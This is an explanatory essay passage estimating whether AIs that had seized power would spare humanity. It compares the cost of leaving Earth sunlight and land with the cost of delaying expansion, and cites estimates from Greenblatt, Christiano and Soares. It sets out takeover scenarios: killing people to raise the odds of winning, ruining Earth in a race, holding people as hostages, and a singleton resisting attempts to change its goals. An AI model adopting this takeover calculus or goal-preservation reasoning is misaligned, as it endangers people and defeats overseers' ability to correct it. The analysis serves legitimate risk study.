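If the AI leaves people their sunlight, it loses a small share of energy permanently. If it delays its expansion for their sake, the delay happens only once but holds back everything it plans to do.

To compare them, let 1 stand for the value an AI would get from all the resources it could ever use if it ignored people. Let w be the value it places on people's survival, on the same scale, and let c be the fraction of its resources it must give up to spare them. If each unit of resources is worth the same to it, it will spare people if

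w > c

An AI that used only the Sun's energy would give up one part in 2.2 billion of it by leaving Earth its light. The Sun will shine for about another five billion years, so waiting a month to start collecting sunlight would lose one part in 60 billion of what remains. Leaving Earth its light forever would therefore give up as much sunlight as a delay of about 2.3 years. To do both, the AI would need to value people's survival at slightly more than one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's remaining light.

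The comparison reverses for an AI that spreads beyond the solar system. If it used 100 billion stars like the Sun, Earth's sunlight would be a far smaller share of its energy. But a delay at the start would set back everything that followed, and distant galaxies would move out of reach in the meantime as the universe expands. The table assumes that those galaxies become unreachable at a steady rate over ten billion years.

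| What the AI gives up | Its situation | Cost, and the weight needed to outweigh it |
|---|---|---|
| **Earth's sunlight, forever** | It uses only the Sun | 1 in 2.2 billion |
| **Earth's sunlight, forever** | It uses 100 billion similar stars | 1 in 220 billion billion |
| **One month, once** | It uses only the Sun | 1 in 60 billion |
| **One month, once** | It expands to other galaxies | 1 in 120 billion |
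| **One month, once** | It discounts the future by 10% a year | About 1 in 120 |

The last row shows why impatience is dangerous. If an AI values next year's energy about 10% less than this year's, a month's delay makes its whole future about 0.8% less valuable. Discounting doesn't change the fraction of that value it would lose by leaving Earth its sunlight, because Earth takes the same share of the AI's energy every year. An impatient AI might therefore be willing to leave a gap for Earth in its finished Dyson sphere, but ruin the planet while rushing to build the sphere.

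Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reaches similar figures for a patient AI in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, and would mean giving up well under a billionth of the resources AIs could eventually reach. Christiano estimates this share at between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion.

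#### Survival may be cheaper than land

People could survive without Earth. Shelters that used as much power as the world does now would need one part in 19 trillion of the Sun's output, or about 1/9,000 of the sunlight Earth receives. Greenblatt points out that an AI that cared only a tiny amount about people might boil the oceans and keep everyone in a shelter. It might also scan their brains and run them as software, which he thinks could take about a trillionth of its resources. He counts this as death for anyone who would not have agreed to it.

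An AI could give up much more by sparing Earth's land than by sparing its sunlight, because it might want the planet's material. Earth has about three millionths of the mass of the solar system. Nearly all the rest is in the Sun, which is mostly hydrogen and helium. If an AI could build only with material from the planets, Earth would be about one part in 450 of its supply. Leaving the planet whole would then take almost five million times as much concern for people as leaving them its sunlight. The AI might still take the other planets first, and if it cared about people at all, it could wait to see whether it ever needed Earth.

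### Would an AI care even that much?

Christiano thinks it quite possible that an AI would leave people the energy and land they need. He notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is only about $100 a year, and that people spend far more than that to protect the environment, to help others they mostly don't care about, and even to honour gods they don't believe in. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy too, and sees many ways it could come to care slightly about the civilisation that created it. It could also come to dislike that civilisation slightly, and because sparing people would take such a small share of its resources, even a slight dislike could decide the outcome.

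Greenblatt estimates about an 85% chance that an AI that had seized power would care at least slightly about people or have some outside reason to keep them alive. He then allows a 20% chance that this motive would not be enough, because the AI was impatient, was competing with others, or neglected such a low priority. That leaves about a 70% chance that a small motive would keep industrial expansion from killing most people. After allowing for AIs that care more about people or don't want to expand quickly, he estimates about a 25% chance that expansion would kill a large fraction of people.

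A commenter on Greenblatt's essay gave at most a 10–15% chance that an AI that had seized power would care about people even slightly. The commenter argued that an AI would care about people in the right way only if attempts to align it had gone very well, in which case it probably would not have seized power. Soares likewise thinks that making a superintelligence care about people even a tiny bit would be almost as hard as aligning it completely.

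He also doubts that an AI's slight concern would be for people as they are. People who want to protect nature might still end wild animals' suffering and change much else to suit their taste. Similarly, an AI might replace people with something it liked better. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* compares this to eliminating the mosquitoes that kill children, and suggests that an AI might keep an edited version of humanity.

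An AI might also discard a slight concern for people. Bostrom notes that an agent may simplify its goals if storing part of them takes more resources than that part is likely to be worth. This might seem to apply to a concern for people that has less than a billionth of the weight of everything else. But storing that concern would take very little memory, and the AI would have to decide to discard it before it had affected the AI's decision about Earth.

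The disagreement is about what a superintelligence would want, not how much it would give up by leaving people the energy and land they need. Its preferences might be very different from those of current models, and estimates that range from 10% to 85% reflect how little anyone knows about what they would be. Still, Christiano's argument shows that an AI with almost no concern for people could produce very different results from one with no concern, so being confident that an AI would be misaligned is not enough to be confident that everyone would die.

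### Would it keep people for trade or as a hedge?

Soares thinks being useful wouldn't protect people from a sufficiently capable AI that had no concern for them, because it could always find a more useful way to arrange their atoms, such as a better trading partner or a machine that didn't need to be paid. He adds that now that machines do the work horses did, the remaining horses are there because some people like having them around.

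Yudkowsky also argues that an AI might get more of what it values by using Earth's sunlight itself than by leaving it to people and trading with them. Comparative advantage shows only that trade can benefit both sides while both exist. European settlers in the Americas could have traded peacefully with the inhabitants, but many profited more from taking their land.

The mere possibility that people will become valuable later could give a singleton a reason to keep them alive as a hedge. One comment on Yudkowsky's essay compares humanity to an inherited work of art that costs a dollar a year to store and might someday find a buyer. The buyer could be an alien civilisation that wanted humans alive. Aliens might also refuse to trust an AI that had destroyed its creators. Christiano adds that the AI might not be sure its victory was real. Others could create simulated AIs that wrongly believed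 they had defeated humanity, and reward the ones that treated people kindly.

If waiting a month for people's sake would lose the AI one part in 120 billion of everything it could ever have, even unlikely buyers could be worth considering. With a one-in-a-million chance of meeting a buyer, the AI should keep people if that buyer would give it more than one part in 120,000 of that total. If the chance were one in a hundred, one part in 1.2 billion would be enough.

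Soares accepts that an AI might sell people to aliens, but he thinks it could do so by storing the state of their brains. Storing people this way would not leave anyone the use of land or sunlight. Other readers doubted that aliens would care how an AI had treated people, because harming someone who can't retaliate is little evidence of how the AI would treat an equal. Greenblatt mentions a worse possibility, in which an AI keeps people to threaten someone who cares about them. This reply therefore gives some reason to doubt that everyone would die, but little reason to expect the survivors to live well.

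### What changes without rivals?

A singleton would lose little by waiting, while an AI with a rival could lose a lot. Suppose two equally large AIs double in size every month until they have claimed all resources, which they then divide in proportion to their size. If one pauses for a month, it will be half as large as the other and end up with a third of all resources instead of half. To accept that loss of a sixth, it would have to value people's survival at more than 1 in 6 on the scale used above. A patient singleton that used only the solar system would lose one part in 60 billion.

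Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after AIs take over. AIs fighting each other may seize resources from people or expand at full speed, even if they would all prefer to leave Earth alone. They could all agree to wait so that none fell behind, but each would need some assurance that the others had stopped. Soares expects few long struggles over resources because he thinks one AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, people are in greater danger from an AI that is indifferent to them than from conflict between AIs.

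An AI could kill people while taking control, even if it would have spared them afterwards. If killing them raised its chance of winning by one percentage point, letting them live would mean giving up a hundredth of what it hoped to gain, and slight concern for them would no longer be enough to make it spare them. Greenblatt estimates that the takeover itself would kill about a quarter of people on average in the cases where industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction. In total, he thinks about half of all people would die if misaligned AIs took over, with a 25% chance of extinction. John Clark Levin disagrees with some of this reasoning. He expects people to resist rather than die passively as industry expands, so he thinks either relatively few people would die or everyone would.

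Once a singleton was secure, people would be a much smaller threat to it. Soares argues that it might still kill them, because they could build a rival superintelligence and watching them constantly might be harder than killing them. Shulman replied that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person. If the guards for each person used 100 W, as much as a human body, all the guards together would need only another 0.8 TW. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make serious trouble from humanity extremely unlikely using less than a trillionth of its resources.

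Under a singleton, people would also have no second AI to ally with and nowhere else to move. But several AIs that agreed to ignore people could leave them equally powerless.

An aligned singleton could guarantee people far more energy than they have now. If it reserved 1% of the Sun's output for them, each person alive today could have about 470 TW, or 23 times what the whole world uses. They could not use that much on Earth because of the waste heat, but the singleton could keep heavy industry in space and leave the planet to them. No company or rival AI could outbid them for their share.

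Nobody could force a singleton to keep this promise, but it might keep it anyway. Bostrom argues that an agent has a reason to preserve its present goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them in the future. A singleton that wanted people to have 1% of the Sun's output would therefore try to keep wanting that. By the same reasoning, a singleton that was indifferent to people would resist any attempt to make it care about them.

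The next table compares a secure singleton with two equal AIs racing to expand. All three AIs place the same value on people's survival, are patient, and use only the solar system. The table also assumes that leaving Earth intact would require them to wait a month and give up one part in 450 of their building material.

| Value of people's survival | Singleton | Two AIs in a race |
|---|---|---|
| **Zero** | People lose everything | People lose everything |
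| **1 in a trillion** | People lose Earth but may survive in shelters | People probably lose everything |
| **1 in 100** | People keep Earth | People lose Earth unless the AIs agree to wait |
| **1 in 4** | People keep Earth | People keep Earth |

In the second row, the singleton would build shelters only if doing so delayed its expansion by less than about two days. Down the singleton's column, the outcome changes from the loss of everything to the safety of the whole planet because the singleton's goals differ from row to row. A singleton could save people with less concern for them than competing AIs would need, but it would need some. If there were two AIs and only one cared about people, the other could overtake it while it stopped to protect them, and use Earth anyway.
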